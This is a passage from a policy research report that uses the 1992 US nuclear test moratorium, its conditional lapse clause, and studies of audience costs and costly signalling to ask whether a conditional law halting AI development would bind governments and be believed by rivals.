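The law on nuclear tests grew out of a disagreement about safety. In 1992 the House passed a one-year halt that would end if the former Soviet Union tested. A Senate committee preferred to let the president hold any test he certified was for safety. In the Senate debate on 3 August, Senator Bennett Johnston defended the committee's version with a list of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons. Many warheads still lacked explosives that were hard to set off by accident, or cores that could survive a fire, and he argued that designers needed tests to add these features.

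The amendment by Senator Mark Hatfield, later known as Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell, met this concern without allowing tests indefinitely. It stopped all tests until July 1993, about nine months after the law eventually passed. The government could then hold up to five a year and 15 in total. Each year one test could check the reliability of an existing weapon and one could be for Britain, while the rest had to be of warheads fitted with new safety features. Before each year's tests, the government had to send Congress a report and wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to stop them. No tests would be allowed after 30 September 1996. The Senate approved the amendment by 68 votes to 26.

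The exception for foreign tests came later, and a bargain with the White House made it much wider. Graham writes in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* that earlier drafts referred to Russia, but the sponsors agreed to let a test by any other nation end the restraint. He writes that President George H. W. Bush's White House hoped China would test after the United States had finished its 15 tests, which would release the United States from the ban. Bush disliked the law but signed it on 2 October 1992, weeks before the presidential election. It was part of a bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. The last American nuclear test had taken place nine days before he signed.

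### Why nobody held the fifteen tests

Thomas Graham was acting head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small body linked to the State Department, when the new Clinton administration had to decide what to do after July 1993. By his account, every national security agency at first wanted to hold the 15 tests. He opposed the tests for three reasons.

First, the tests had little technical purpose. The armed forces had no interest in buying the safety devices, which would have cost about $6 billion. One of these was a fire-resistant core for bombs carried by aircraft that were no longer on alert. The laboratories had rarely tested existing weapons for reliability. Britain used the Nevada site for its own tests, but neither the laboratories nor Congress would have accepted a programme run only for Britain.

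Graham's other reasons were diplomatic. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, were due to decide whether to extend it permanently. Many of them expected a complete test ban in return for keeping that promise. If America resumed testing, Russia and France would probably end the testing halts they had declared, and a permanent extension might become impossible. New tests would also have made it harder for America in its efforts to persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory.

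At a cabinet-level meeting in May 1993, the secretaries of state and defence, Warren Christopher and Les Aspin, said the political deal of 1992 had been for 15 tests, so the government should hold them. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, asked for two weeks to study the matter. She came back with two laboratory experts, who said the stockpile would remain safe and reliable for at least ten years even if the government did nothing. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he would want tests only if O'Leary told him he needed them. The meeting ended without agreement, and on 3 July Clinton announced that the halt would continue as long as no other country tested.

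In early September, intelligence reports showed that China was about to test a nuclear weapon. Clinton's advisers met again, and many people expected them to reverse the policy. Instead Aspin, who had wanted the US tests in May, said, "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do." The others agreed. China exploded its device in October. The United States did not test in response, either then or when France tested in 1995 and 1996.

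Graham wrote this account more than twenty years later, about a debate in which he was on the winning side. He wrongly recalls that China had not tested for several years before 1993, when it had tested twice in 1992. But his main point fits what happened. Clinton had made his moratorium conditional on other countries not testing, and when China tested within three months, no one in the discussions wanted to resume American tests.

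### The clause takes effect, then lapses

China tested again in June 1996. Later that month the Senate voted 53 to 45 to set aside an amendment that would have let the president authorise underground tests in limited circumstances after the law's 30 September deadline. Its sponsors were Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, and Harry Reid, a Democrat from Nevada, where the American tests had taken place.

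This vote is good evidence that a conditional law can outlast the majority that wrote it. Democrats controlled the Senate in 1992 but held only 47 seats by 1996, so they needed Republican votes to keep the clause. The senators who kept it may have cared less about the 1992 law than about the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which negotiators were close to finishing. Clinton signed the treaty six days before the clause took effect.

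The ban on US tests lasted just over 19 months. It ended automatically when India tested on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan tested later that month. No official had to certify the test and Congress did not have to vote. The following year the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, so no statute or treaty in force prevented the United States from testing underground below the size limit set by a 1974 treaty.

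The United States has held no nuclear tests since the prohibition lapsed. Successive presidents kept the halt as a matter of policy, even George W. Bush, who opposed the test ban treaty. Congress never restored the prohibition. It rewrote the section in January 2013 to add the rule against paying for the capability to test in the atmosphere, but the text and notes reproduced by Counsel Stack show that it left the underground clause and its date of 30 September 1996 unchanged. The Indian and Pakistani tests therefore still meet the condition for lifting the prohibition. If Congress had changed the date to January 2013, a new prohibition would have begun, but it would have lasted only until North Korea's next test the following month.

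### Trump's order and the allegation against China

On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. The Energy Department, not the military, runs nuclear explosive tests. Three days later its secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would check parts of a weapon without causing a nuclear explosion. Trump kept saying that Russia and China were testing in secret. On 5 November President Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on preparing for Russian tests.

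"Equal" could refer to very small explosions. The United States counts any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction as a test and conducts only experiments that stay below that point. It has conducted 34 of these since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service. Since 2019 the State Department has reported that Russia conducted experiments that produced such a chain reaction.

The administration made a more specific accusation in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had held a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had tried to hide its activities by muffling the shock waves. China denied the accusations. The organisation that monitors the test ban treaty said its network had recorded two very small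 tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. They were far weaker than the tremors from an explosion of about 500 tons, roughly the smallest the network can reliably detect, and the organisation could not determine their cause. The State Department maintained that an explosion was by far the most likely explanation.

The allegation has no effect on American law, because the tests of 1998 had already lifted the ban. The restraints on a president are now mostly practical. The Congressional Research Service estimates that resuming testing would take 24 to 36 months from a decision, so on that schedule an order given in October 2025 would not produce an explosion before October 2027. Under an older government plan, a simple test might be possible in six to ten months if the president waived the usual rules. By early October 2026 there had been no report of an American nuclear explosion.

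### How the clauses compare

The table sets the two laws beside the certification rule that preceded the anti-satellite ban.

| | Certification rule, 1984 | Anti-satellite ban, 1985 | Nuclear clause, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct mattered | The United States' own | The Soviet Union's | Any foreign state's |
| Who judged the condition | The president | The president, on one stated fact | Nobody named |
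| Duration | One year | One year, renewed twice | No end date |
| Easiest way out | Sign the certificate | Fire at a star | Wait for any country to test |
| What happened | Satellite destroyed 24 days after certification | No more satellites hit before cancellation | Ban lapsed after 19 months, halt continued |

The two anti-satellite rules are the closest thing here to an experiment, because Congress passed them little more than a year apart and they applied to the same president, missile and Soviet halt. The first let Reagan test 15 days after sending Congress a certificate. The second made testing depend on Soviet conduct, and he could no longer test. The change in wording most likely explains the difference, though the September test had already shown that the missile could hit a satellite, which may have made another test slightly less urgent.

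Naming one rival also made the ban last longer. During the 1980s, only a Soviet test could have lifted the ban, and the Soviet Union wanted it to continue. Under the nuclear clause, a test by any country could end the American restraint, including countries that had no interest in preserving it. India's quarrel was with Pakistan and China, and it had refused to sign the test ban treaty. Its tests were no evidence of whether Russia was keeping to the bargain.

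A clause limited to Russia would have had a different weakness, because China could have tested while the United States stayed bound. That would have been harder to defend as China became a stronger nuclear power. The sponsors could have named both countries, but they were trying to satisfy the White House, which wanted an exception that was easy to meet.

The clause does not say who decides whether another country has tested. This did no harm in 1998, because India and Pakistan announced their tests, but it would have mattered if the only evidence had been two faint tremors in western China. The clause also does not define a nuclear test or require proof of one. A president who wanted to resume testing could have relied on his own officials' view, and opponents would have had to ask a court to decide what had happened underground in another country. The anti-satellite ban would at least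 have required Reagan to sign a specific claim and send it to Congress.

Each renewal of the anti-satellite ban also gave Congress a chance to correct the text. In 1986 it reset the date after which Soviet tests would count, and banned the test itself rather than spending on it. It could also have addressed the shots aimed at stars, but chose not to. The nuclear clause has no end date, so Congress has not had to reconsider it and has left its condition uncorrected since 1998.

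### Did anyone still want the tests?

The anti-satellite ban would prove little if the Air Force had already lost interest in the weapon, as some people thought at the time. In August 1985 Brown told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the system was obsolete and that the Air Force might cancel it within months in favour of a laser.

The administration's behaviour over the next two years suggests that it wanted to test the weapon. For the 1987 fiscal year, the Air Force asked for $278 million to continue research on the weapon and $30 million to start buying it. The Air Force also went to the trouble of firing it at stars, and Reagan published an appeal under his own name for relief from the ban. So in 1986 and 1987 the ban stopped the government from running tests it wanted to run while its rival complied.

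By 1988 the missile programme was over budget and had technical problems, and the Pentagon might have cancelled it even without the ban. But the ban had contributed to these problems. According to Reagan's paper, the Pentagon had restructured the programme because of two years of limits on its funding and testing. Each year without proper tests delayed the missile further and made it less attractive to fund. The restraint had therefore made resuming tests less tempting. A halt has the opposite effect when it lets the side that resumes gain a larger lead.

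The ban bound the president but not Congress, like the statutory limits in Schelling's example of an American executive negotiating abroad. The House majority that had imposed the ban still supported it, but could have dropped it at the next renewal without repealing anything.

The United States had very little reason to resume nuclear testing, which explains much more of the nuclear case than the clause does. If the clause had been what prevented tests, they should have resumed after May 1998, but they did not, under presidents of both parties. The United States had already conducted 1,054 tests, more than any other country, and had better computers for using the results. Several opponents of testing have argued that new tests would mainly help Russia and China catch up.

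The laboratories also came to benefit from the halt. Clinton set up a programme to maintain the weapons through computer simulation and experiments without a nuclear explosion. For 2026, the administration requested $4.2 billion for the programme's research and engineering, $1.1 billion more than the year before. The people best placed to say that the country needed to test again had well-funded work that depended on the halt continuing. In 2024 the head of the agency that runs the programme said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

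But the 1992 law stopped tests that many officials wanted. The Bush administration was still testing when it passed, and most of Clinton's cabinet wanted to resume. Without the nine-month pause, Clinton would have had to end a working test programme himself. Because testing had already stopped when he took office, Christopher and Aspin had to argue for starting again. The pause also gave O'Leary's experts time to show how little the tests would add. It was the law's main effect, and the conditional clause at the end has mattered much less.

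That effect depended on the country finding out that it could manage without tests. An existing warhead still works without tests, but a company that stops training AI models goes without the better model that training would have produced, and that model may be worth more the longer the pause lasts. A government that halted AI development would likely feel the pressure Reagan felt in 1986, when the weapon he wanted was unfinished and his rival already had one.

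## Do voters punish a government that abandons its pledge?

A government under that kind of pressure might still keep to its law if it expected voters to punish a breach. In experiments, people give lower ratings to a hypothetical president who goes back on his word, but a plausible excuse removes most of the penalty. Scholars who study real crises have found much less evidence of such a penalty.

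### How an audience cost can make a leader believable

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Neither knows whether the other would fight, and statements that carry no penalty for bluffing can't settle the question. But domestic audiences punish a leader who backs down, and this punishment, called an audience cost, grows as the public confrontation goes on.

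An invented example shows why the penalty for dropping a threat matters. Suppose a leader wants a disputed island worth 4 to him, and would neither gain nor lose by letting it go at once. War would bring a net loss of 2 to a resolute leader and 6 to a hesitant one. If both could drop a threat without penalty, both would make one, and the rival would learn nothing from it. Now suppose a leader who drops the threat loses 3. If the rival refuses to yield, the resolute leader fights, because he would rather lose 2 than 3, while the hesitant leader backs down and loses 3. On average, the resolute leader gains from making the threat if the rival has more than a 33⅓% chance of yielding. The hesitant leader needs a chance above about 43%. If the chance is 40%, only a resolute leader will make the threat, so the rival can believe it.

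If the audience cost rose to 7, the hesitant leader would fight too, since backing down would be worse for him than war. The threat would then commit him to a war he had never wanted. A halt law would bind a government that wanted to race only if voters had this effect on it.

Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, usually a democracy, is less likely to back down. For this to hold, voters have to notice that the leader has broken his word, mind this more than they like the result, and have some way of punishing him. The rival also has to know all this. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, asks how voters could learn enough to judge. In his model, they rely partly on politicians, who have their own motives, and partly on media reports that may be inaccurate or biased. Voters would have the same difficulty with AI, because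 few of them could tell for themselves whether a foreign laboratory had trained a prohibited system.

### What people think of a president who breaks his word

Michael Tomz (2007) designed the experiment that most later researchers have adapted. He asked about 1,100 American adults to judge a president's response when one country invaded another. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops, but the United States still stayed out. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. Of those who disapproved, 72% complained that the president had said one thing and done another.

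The president in Tomz's study failed to carry out a threat, whereas a government that repealed a halt would be doing something it had promised not to do. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested a promise of that kind on 2,226 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They were younger and better educated than the population, but the results were similar across groups. The table shows the share who approved of how the president handled the crisis.

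| What the president said | What he did | Approval | Approval if he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened to send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Approval was 12 points lower for a president who sent troops after promising to stay out than for one who sent troops as he had threatened. This is the closest available measure of how much approval a government might lose by abandoning a halt. But the gap shrank to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, if the president cited new information that intervening was in the national interest and said that military experts agreed. People also approved more of a president who threatened to send troops but then stayed out for such reasons than of one who had stayed out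 all along.

Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) introduced this excuse in an earlier experiment. In it, 39% approved of a president who dropped a threat because of new information, compared with 33% for one who had never made a threat, but the difference could have been due to chance. Levy and colleagues later tested the two parts of the excuse separately. New intelligence and the agreement of experts each reduced the penalty, and intelligence reduced it slightly more.

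Two things may explain why breaking a promise to stay out hurt the president less than breaking a threat. People were more likely to assume, without being told, that a president who went in after all had learned something new. They may also have understood "we will stay out" to mean "for now", whereas the threat stated what would trigger it. If the vagueness of the promise did protect the president, voters should find it easier to hold a government to a conditional law, which specifies what would release it. The experiment did not test this.

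Voters may punish an empty threat partly because they dislike the threat itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated this "belligerence cost" from the penalty for inconsistency. They found that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that reactions vary widely between groups of voters. A promise to halt AI threatens nobody, so a government that broke one would face only the penalty for inconsistency.

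The figures in the table allow a rough estimate of that part. Suppose that making a threat always lowers a president's approval by one fixed amount, and breaking his word lowers it by another. The president who dropped his threat lost both amounts, 22 points in total. The president who broke his promise to stay out lost approval only for inconsistency, but the president in the comparison had lost approval for making a threat, so the 12-point gap is the inconsistency penalty minus the threat penalty. If both assumptions hold, the inconsistency penalty is 17 points and the threat penalty is 5, so the real penalty for breaking a promise could be somewhat larger than 12 points.

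Voters may also dislike a reversal because it makes the leader look incompetent. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019) argue in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* that earlier experiments did not separate this judgement from concern for the nation's reputation, and that perceived incompetence explains more of the penalty than reputation does. A new government that repealed its predecessor's halt would be less exposed to this criticism, because it could blame its predecessor for the mistake.

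### Trade, climate and party loyalty

All these experiments concern military crises, whereas an AI halt would regulate an industry. Trade agreements are a closer comparison. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, tested whether people care more about a leader keeping an agreement or about the policy itself. People with firm views on trade reacted little when told that a decision would break an agreement, while people without firm views reacted more. If the same is true of AI, most of the punishment for a repeal would come from people with no strong opinion about AI, who are also the least likely to follow the subject.

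Experiments on climate policy are more encouraging for supporters of a halt. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own non-binding emissions target. Even so, *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2020) found that Americans supported cutting emissions much more in scenarios where their government had joined the agreement. A pledge can therefore increase support for the policy as well as the political damage from dropping it.

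The same two researchers found in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022) that foreign criticism made Americans more favourable to keeping the Paris commitments. Criticism had more effect when the government had partly complied than when it had done nothing, but a partly compliant government could also weaken the criticism by replying to it. A government that wanted to escape a halt might similarly raise the computing threshold instead of repealing the law, then point to everything the law still banned.

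The basic finding has held up outside the United States. Davies and Johns surveyed 2,235 people for *Audience Costs Among the British Public* (2013) and found that prime ministers face audience costs too, though their size depended on the crisis. More recently, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues repeated several well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in seven democracies, among them Brazil, India and Nigeria, and generally replicated the American results.

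A real president would also have a party defending him. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) reports two large survey experiments in which people learned what the parties thought of the president's conduct. This information strongly affected whether backing down hurt him. If both parties supported repealing a halt, few voters would hear anyone call it a broken promise. If only the president's party supported it, many of his own voters would probably accept his reasons.

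### Why real crises show so little of this

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the seizure of American hostages in Iran. They found hardly any cases in which such costs mattered. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, so it was hard to show they had broken one. Voters cared more about whether a policy had good results than about whether it matched an earlier statement. No public that wanted to avoid a fight punished its leader for an empty threat. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) studied about a dozen crises between great powers and also found little sign that audience costs had shaped them.

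Leaders who do make a clear threat can explain in several ways why they dropped it. Snyder and Borghard list some from earlier research. A leader can say that the opponent's action wasn't the kind he meant, that a concession on another issue has made a response unnecessary, or that a token gesture has already carried out the threat. A government under a halt law could describe a new way of training AI as something the law was never meant to cover, much as the Air Force did when it aimed at stars.

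Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs are hard to observe when they work. A leader who expects a heavy penalty won't make a threat he might have to drop, so the broken threats that historians can study come mostly from leaders who expected a light one. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz set out this problem in 2001. It also affects the record of repealed laws. A government that wanted to abandon its law but feared the voters might never introduce a repeal bill, so there would be no failed repeal to count.

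This reply makes the theory difficult to test, because it predicts that the best evidence will be missing. Snyder and Borghard offer another reason why leaders rarely bluff, which is that empty threats are bad policy whatever voters think. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) tried to work around the missing evidence by modelling how countries escalate disputes and estimating the audience costs that would best explain the countries' behaviour. Their estimates use real behaviour but depend on the model being right.

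Passing a statute deals with the critics' first point, because legislators have to write down what they are forbidding, so a government can't easily deny making a promise. It does less to address their second point, that voters judge results. Julia Gillard's carbon price and George H. W. Bush's tax rise both broke explicit promises and did political damage, but many voters disliked the taxes anyway. Repealing a halt wouldn't impose a charge on anyone, and voters who wanted better AI might even welcome it.

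### Who could punish China's leaders?

Democracies may not have as large an advantage over autocracies as Fearon expected. Jessica Weeks (2008) pointed out that senior officials can punish a leader even where voters can't. The officials need a reason to act and the ability to coordinate, and foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is at risk. In her analysis of military disputes, democracies did no better than most autocracies, including single-party states. The main exceptions were regimes in which the leader controlled the officials who might have removed him.

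When Weeks wrote, China was a single-party state that changed leaders regularly. Xi Jinping has since ended the limit on presidential terms and removed many of his rivals. His colleagues are therefore less able to punish him for anything, and they are unlikely to unite against him over a broken pledge to a foreign power.

Ordinary Chinese people can also put pressure on the government. Jessica Chen Weiss (2013) argues that foreigners can judge how far the government is willing to compromise from how it handles nationalist protests. Protests are risky to allow because they can turn against the government and are hard to stop once they have grown. In 1999 the authorities allowed demonstrations after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which made it riskier for them to look weak. In 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, they prevented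 protests, which made it easier to settle the dispute.

Citizens with this kind of nationalist anger punish a government for giving way to foreigners. Their anger would give China's leaders little reason to keep a halt in place, and it could make a halt harder to maintain if people came to see it as an American demand. Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) did find in survey experiments that Chinese citizens disapproved of inaction more when it followed an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of vague tough talk that the government didn't act on, and they were more accepting of restraint when the government said restraint would lead to success later.

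Citizens also need to hear about a broken promise before they can object to it. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press for this reason. Chinese censors could keep a resumed AI programme out of the news, or present it as an answer to American cheating. The Chinese government would therefore probably lose very little support at home by abandoning a halt, unless many Chinese people had independently come to fear the technology.

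### How the condition changes the penalty

If the rival openly breaks its side of the bargain, a government that resumes development breaks no promise. Voters then have little reason to punish it, as the legislators intended, and some might be angrier with a government that stayed bound while its rival raced ahead.

A government that abandons its pledge while the rival is complying will probably face a larger penalty from voters. It can't use the one justification its own law recognises, and anyone can check its conduct against the law. But voters may accept excuses that aren't in the statute. In the experiment, the new information that nearly eliminated the penalty was about American interests, not another state's broken promise. A government could say that researchers had made the systems safe, or that hospitals needed them, and cite experts who agreed.

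The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement is a discouraging example. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments when President Trump left the agreement in May 2018. In a CNN poll that month, 63% of Americans said the United States should not withdraw, but Trump's approval rating barely moved. The agreement was his predecessor's, and he had campaigned against it, so voters who cared about consistency could credit him with keeping his own promise. The experiments don't test what happens when an election comes between the promise and the breach, because in them the same president makes and breaks the promise.

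If the rival's compliance is in dispute, the government can use the condition as an excuse to abandon its pledge and say it is obeying the law. It may also have secret intelligence that its critics can't check. Such claims can be hard for outsiders to settle, as the allegation that China held a secret nuclear test in 2020 shows.

In August 2019 the United States also left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 after a dispute of this kind. It had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and Russia denied it. NATO allies supported the withdrawal. Some Democrats objected, but Trump suffered no visible political damage at home. The American evidence may well have been sound, but most voters had no way to judge it, and a government with weaker evidence could have made the same accusation.

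In the worked example, State A needed an exit cost of at least 1 to keep its law. Suppose that punishment by the whole electorate would impose an exit cost of 1.5, and that voters who believe the rival has cheated don't punish the government. If a fifth of voters believe this, the exit cost is 1.2 and the law holds. If half believe it, the exit cost is 0.75 and the government abandons the law. The law stops binding once more than a third of voters believe the rival has cheated, and at least that share of American voters will often believe a president who says so.

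A conditional pledge gives a government that wants to leave a reason to accuse its rival of violations, even if the rival is complying. An unconditional pledge to halt wouldn't offer that excuse, but far fewer legislators would vote for one.

### Would voters defend an AI halt?

Polls have found majorities in favour of slowing or stopping advanced AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023 YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of risks to humanity, then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It found that 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked a different question soon afterwards and estimated that 51% supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it.

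In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who oppose the technology outright and people who would accept it given evidence of safety. A government repealing a halt would direct its excuse to the second group, claiming that this evidence now existed.

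People also seem willing to put caution ahead of winning an AI race. In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But a controlled approach could mean much less than a halt. All these polls predate 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

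None of them asked about a broken pledge. A better test would describe a repeal and vary the circumstances at random. For example, it might ask (the wording is invented):

> "The United States and China have both stopped developing the most advanced AI. Inspectors report that China is keeping to its halt. Congress has now repealed the American halt. Do you approve or disapprove?"

Other respondents would read that the inspectors disagreed, that China had resumed, or that the United States had never passed a halt. Comparing the groups' answers would measure the penalty directly, and researchers could then ask respondents whether the repeal would change their vote.

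Even a small number of switched votes could matter in a close election. If a repeal lowered approval by 12 points, as in the experiment, and one in ten of the people who turned against the government moved their vote to its main opponent, 1.2% of voters would switch. That would change the margin between the two parties by 2.4 points. Trump won the popular vote in 2024 by about 1.5 points. But a government that expected a decisive lead in AI might accept that loss, or expect faster growth and cheaper medicine to win the votes back before the next election. The penalty would also be much smaller if the main opposition party supported the repeal, because angry voters would have no major party to switch to.

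## Do foreign governments and publics believe a conditional pledge?

Even if voters would punish a government for repealing the law, this makes a rival more willing to halt only if the rival expects that punishment, which it can't observe in advance. The rival can read the statute, but a government that doesn't expect the statute's condition to be met gives up almost nothing by passing it.

### What a rival can infer from the law

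Suppose State B is watching State A, as in the worked example. A's government is either sincere and would keep its halt once B had stopped, or insincere and would repeal the law and race. B initially thinks there is a 40% chance that A is sincere. A then passes a halt law with a start condition.

How far B should revise its estimate depends on how likely each kind of government was to pass such a law. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

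P(sincere, given the law) = 0.4*s* / (0.4*s* + 0.6*i*)

where *s* is the chance that a sincere government would pass the law and *i* is the chance that an insincere one would. The table uses invented values.

| Chance a sincere government passes it | Chance an insincere government passes it | B's new estimate that A is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 40% |
| 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 86% |
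| 60% | 90% | 31% |

If sincere and insincere governments are equally likely to pass the law, B learns nothing from it about which kind it faces. This is roughly the case when the law has only a start condition, because an insincere government gives up nothing as long as B keeps racing. Meanwhile, that government looks reasonable and can blame B for the lack of progress.

B's estimate rises to 86% only if insincere governments almost never pass such laws. In the version of the example where halting alone would be disastrous, B needed an estimate of about 85%. To reach that from 40%, B has to think a sincere government is more than eight times as likely as an insincere one to pass the law.

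Passing the law could even do harm. Sincere governments might prefer to negotiate a treaty or simply stop, while insincere ones might be drawn to a law that requires nothing of them. In the last row, B's estimate falls to 31%, just below the one-in-three chance it needed to halt under the original, milder stakes. As a result, B won't halt, although it would have if A hadn't passed the law.

A lapse condition is better evidence that A is sincere, because A has to stop first and an insincere government would dislike the losses. But an insincere government that expected B to follow quickly might accept a few months of losses for the chance to race alone afterwards.

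### Four kinds of cost

A government can make its promise more informative by attaching a cost to it. Fearon distinguished two ways to do this, tying hands and sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more, based on when the government pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Instalment costs fall due over time whether or not the government keeps its word. For example, a country that builds a military base abroad to show it will defend an ally must keep paying to run it. With reducible costs, the government pays at the outset but recovers the costs if it does what it said. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which reduce a country's losses if it carries out its threat to fight.

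*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Effect of keeping the promise | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | Public commitments to test AI models, votes in international bodies |
| Sunk | At the outset | None | Licensing rules for algorithms, large testing facilities |
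| Instalment | Over time | None | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of AI chips |
| Reducible | At the outset | Recovers some of the cost | More interpretable AI models, work on investment standards |

A rival would learn little about a halt from most of these examples. A government could build testing facilities and fund interpretable models while planning to race, because both would also help it develop AI. A rival would learn more from an accounting of AI chips, since a record of how data centres use them could reveal a prohibited training run.

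On its own, a statute with a start condition places very little burden on the government. Its sponsors spent some effort passing it, and it constrains the government only as far as voters, courts or other countries would punish a repeal. Until B halts, the government bears no ongoing burden under the statute, and it has put up nothing that it could later recover.

With a lapse condition, the government also gives up AI progress in instalments from the first day, but it can stop by repealing the law. Quek notes that instalments a sender can stop create a commitment problem of their own and may need tied hands to support them. B can see how much progress A has already given up, but still doesn't know whether A will continue.

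### Do people respond to these costs?

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
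|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost did not raise credibility unless the country could recover it. Credibility scores for low sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs were slightly below those for no cost, though the differences could be due to chance. Quek relates the lower scores to Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. High costs did raise credibility, although the gain from high instalment costs over no cost could also be due to chance.

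Comparing one row with another is riskier because different people saw each kind of cost. The wording alone also seems to have affected the ratings, which ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 for the costless threats. In addition, the experiment tested threats, not promises. A country that threatens war can prepare for it and become stronger as a result, whereas a country that wants to look harmless usually has to give up something useful, even if it really is harmless.

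Officials are the ones who would judge a halt law, and some evidence suggests they react much as the public does. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed decision makers from the Israeli parliament and found that tied hands and sunk costs both affected how resolved they thought a leader was. However, governments may seldom use sunk costs on their own. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear-cut cases.

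The costs may also be too small relative to the stakes. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That promise concerns the use of AI rather than a halt to its development, but an insincere government has the same reason to make either one. They conclude that sunk and instalment costs would not expose such a government because, like the ambitious state described earlier, it would bear them to gain trust. They are more hopeful about reducible costs. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its word. Yet a government that expected AI to make it dominant might give up even a very large deposit.

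Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties, which they call power shift and type shift. Power shift means that a state's conduct today is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power. A halt partly avoids this problem while both sides observe it, since neither gains the new power. Type shift means that a government's aims can change, even if the same people stay in office. Suppose B puts the chance that A is sincere at 86%, but thinks a sincere government has a one-in-ten chance of turning insincere within a year. The chance that A will still be sincere then is only 77%, so B keeps racing if halting alone would be disastrous.

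The argument becomes less pessimistic if the rival doubts whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. Such a government needs less reassurance than one that is certain it could. It may also need the restraint to last only until it catches up or the balance of power changes in some other way.

### How foreign publics react to a conditional pledge

The best evidence on how conditional pledges affect people abroad comes from climate policy, where more than 120 countries have made one under the Paris Agreement. Some pledges depend on what other countries do and others on receiving aid. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in ten large emitters: the United States, Mexico, Brazil, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Africa, India, China, Japan and Indonesia. (The paper's introduction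 also lists Turkey, but neither the translations nor the results include it.) The experiments ran in October 2021, the week before the Glasgow climate summit. In September 2026 the University of California institute that issued the study still listed it as a working paper.

In the first experiment, people read that scientists wanted countries to cut emissions by 30% on average by 2030, and chose the cut their own country should promise. Later they learned of another country's pledge, which the researchers had set relative to that answer, and chose again. For someone who had first answered 40%, the other country pledged one of the following at random:

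- 30%, whatever others did
- 30%, plus 10 points more if others agreed to the same
- 40%, whatever others did
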